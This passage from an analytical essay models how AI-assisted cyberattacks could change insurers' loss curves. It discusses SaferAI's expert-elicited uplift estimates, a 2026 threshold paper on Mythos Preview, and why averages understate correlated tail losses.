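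| 900 extra small incidents | $384 million | $384 million | $10 million |
| Tail index of 1.0 | $2 billion | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Shared event | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The results for small incidents and for the shared event hold under any plausible cap, because none of the firms involved has losses near it. The effect of doubling holds as long as the cap is above the resulting loss. The effect of a heavier tail is the most sensitive to the cap, as Chen and Wang warn about such corrections in general, but it does not vanish. With a $1 billion cap, the lower tail index roughly doubles the average yearly loss, from $52 million to $102 million. With a $10 billion cap, the average under the lower index would be $125 million.

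The shape of the loss distribution matters less than it might seem to the effect of doubling the number of incidents. On the lognormal curve that passes through Cyentia's median and 95th percentile, doubling raises the 1-in-200 largest loss by about 50%, compared with 78% in the baseline.

Even with policy limits, an insurer is exposed to years in which all its policyholders' risk rises together. In *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022), Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues suggest modeling such years with an incident rate that varies at random, driven by factors such as the discovery of exploits in common software or progress in attackers' tools.

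Suppose the firms have 60 incidents in nine years out of ten and 460 in the tenth, when attackers have just obtained a better AI model. The average is still 100, and the 1-in-200 largest event is still about $380 million. But for an insurer that covers each of these firms up to $10 million, the 1-in-200 total yearly payout rises from about $70 million to about $220 million.

### SaferAI's estimates of uplift

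These examples show what each change would do to the curve, but not which changes AI will bring. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, made a detailed attempt to estimate that in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors:

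yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each essential step, such as getting in, gaining higher privileges and moving through the network. Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI. They then asked how it would change if attackers had unrestricted use of a model that could solve certain benchmark tasks. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 "capture the flag" exercises, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real flaws from bug bounty programmes.

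Nine of the 43 invited cybersecurity experts gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They covered only one of the nine models, ransomware against small enterprises, because each expert had to make about 50 estimates. For the other eight, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts.

With the best AI of October 2025, yearly harm rose in seven of the nine models, most of all for amateur phishing. The cause varied by model, with AI sometimes raising the number of attacks and sometimes their success or the damage they did.

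Estimated harm fell in the models for state espionage and for ransomware against large enterprises, but this may partly be an artefact. The simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Murray and colleagues turn such ranges into averages with a formula that gives the best guess four times the weight of each end. For example, an invented baseline with a best guess of 10 and a range of 1 to 100 has an average of 23.5. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to 11 but gives a range of 5 to 20, the average falls to 11.5. The estimated harm roughly halves because the top of the range is much lower, even though the expert thinks the typical case has become slightly worse.

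The human panel estimated larger increases than the simulated one, sometimes more than ten times as large for small-enterprise ransomware. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower. The eight models without human estimates may therefore understate the rise.

Murray and colleagues use the term "target uplift" for AI letting attackers take on larger, richer and better defended victims. Their results on target uplift bear most directly on the tail of the loss curve. They tested for it by comparing pairs of models with small and large targets.

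| | Small targets | Large targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware: number of attackers | rises | barely changes |
| Ransomware: successful attacks | large rise | modest rise |
| Infrastructure sabotage: number of attackers | rises less | rises more, mainly with stronger AI |
| Infrastructure sabotage: successful attacks | larger rise | smaller rise |

For ransomware, the change resembles the case of the 900 small incidents, with many more losses but little change at the top of the loss curve. For infrastructure, more attackers turn to large targets but do not succeed much more often. That could still matter, since one successful attack on a large power network might cost more than thousands of ransomware cases. The evidence is thin because the simulated experts supplied most of these numbers.

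The study's "current" AI, which could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, is also out of date. By July 2026 the best models solved about 93% of Cybench, and OpenAI's models have since solved the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. The study's other setting, in which AI can do every task on both benchmarks, is probably now the better guide. Estimated harm is higher still in that setting, and the sabotage models show more sign of attackers moving to large targets.

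### How wide the uncertainty is, and about what

In almost all of the nine models, the range of estimates widened as AI became more capable. The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. For small-enterprise ransomware, a few very high estimates pulled the average above the middle half of the distribution. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. SaferAI had not yet checked the models against real incidents, according to its summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*.

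The width of these ranges shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly harm. It is easy to misread because *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), aims for statements of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages", which sound like points on an exceedance curve. If every expert agreed that the baseline group of firms loses $60 million in an average year, the range would have no width, but one year in 200 would still cost $430 million. The cyber study recognises this limit and suggests modelling rare, extreme damage separately instead of expecting experts to include it in an average.

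Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent. A commenter on SaferAI's summary objected that attackers will turn to profitable attacks and that defenders will respond when losses mount. Suppose there are equally likely to be 100 or 300 attacks, each equally likely to cost $1 million or $3 million. If number and cost are independent, the average total is $400 million, with a 25% chance of the worst case, $900 million. If there are always 300 attacks when each costs $3 million, and 100 when each costs $1 million, the average rises to $500 million and the chance of the worst case doubles to 50%. SaferAI's team agreed that this was a limitation, but they had left such links out because experts would have to estimate them too, perhaps badly. Defenders' reactions would reduce losses, but the models hold defences constant.

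### A threshold model from July 2026

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of multiplication to a newer model, Mythos Preview, to find a common level of danger at which AI companies should add safeguards. The paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides that sum among ten types of attack and estimates that AI would add $67.9 billion a year in harm, a rise of 13.6%, if anyone could use the model. It assumes that releasing the model's weights for anyone to download would double the added harm.

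About 73% of the added harm comes from low-skill attacks such as phishing, payment fraud and ransomware against small firms. Anterola and colleagues assume AI gives defenders no help, and they think this assumption matters most for these attacks. The total added harm would be $43.1 billion if defensive AI cancelled half of the harm from low-skill attacks, and $18.25 billion if it cancelled all of that harm.

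Nearly all of that remainder comes from ransomware and data theft at larger companies, where Anterola and colleagues use a 60% success rate. They take it from a later test in which Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's first simulated network six times in ten. They note that multiplying the chances of each step in a real attack gives 8.4%. Using that rate would reduce the $18 billion for larger companies to about $2.5 billion.

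The paper's table of assumptions also implies a loss curve, although the paper does not plot one. The columns below show the paper's attempts multiplied by its success rates.

| Size of loss | Successful attacks a year before AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million or more | about 38,000 | about 4,500 |
| $50 million or more | about 577 | 1.6 |
| $3 billion or more | 7.2 | 0.003 |

The average rises by 13.6%, while the number of losses above $50 million rises by 0.3%. AI would add a loss of $3 billion or more about once in 380 years. The effect on large losses is small because Anterola and colleagues assume that a model at this level gives little help with attacks that need rare access, long concealment and a strategic purpose. They also hold the damage from each successful attack fixed.

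The first column implies seven losses of at least $3 billion every year, which is hard to reconcile with the record. Henderson and colleagues counted 24 cyber catastrophes of $1 billion or more in 30 years. Their count leaves out large losses at single companies, but those are also rare. Anterola and colleagues chose the numbers in the column to add up to $500 billion and warn that they are not verified counts of events. The total may be about right while the division between small and large losses is wrong.

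Both studies suggest there will be many more small and medium-sized losses, but for different reasons. Murray and colleagues let AI change the damage from each attack and found mixed results for large targets, whereas Anterola and colleagues assumed the largest losses would change little. Neither result is evidence that the tail of the loss distribution will stay the same.

### Why an average says little about the tail

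The average total loss equals the sum of the average individual losses, whether or not those losses are linked. An expected-harm model therefore gives the same result whether 500 firms suffer a loss together once a century or five firms suffer separate losses every year. Anterola and colleagues attribute $35 billion a year to attacks through suppliers, made up of 70 attacks costing $500 million each. One $350 billion attack every ten years would give the same annual average, but the difference would matter greatly to most governments and insurers.

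Links between victims show up in how much the number of incidents varies. Awiszus and colleagues set out the standard formula for the variance of a year's total, in which the variance of the number of claims appears as a separate term:

Var(S) = E[N] × Var(X) + Var(N) × E[X]²

E[N] is the average number of claims and E[X] is their average size. With an average of 100 independent incidents a year, the variance of the number of claims is also 100. Adding the shared event that strikes 500 firms once a century raises the average number only to 105, but the variance to about 2,575. A model that uses only E[N] and E[X] leaves out this increase in variance.

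An expected-harm model could include the tail if its builders added the yearly chance of each shared cause, the share of firms it would reach, and the spread of losses among the victims. The next table shows how much the yearly chance can matter. The model predicts 1,000 victims a year, each losing $1 million, with a tenth of them hit by one large campaign instead of separate attacks. All three rows have the same average loss.

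| How the last tenth of victims arise | Average yearly loss | 1-in-200 yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate attacks, like the rest | $1 billion | about $1.1 billion |
| One campaign every ten years, with 1,000 victims | $1 billion | about $2.0 billion |
| One campaign every hundred years, with 10,000 victims | $1 billion | about $10.9 billion |

None of the 50 or so estimates that Murray and colleagues asked each expert for concerns that split.
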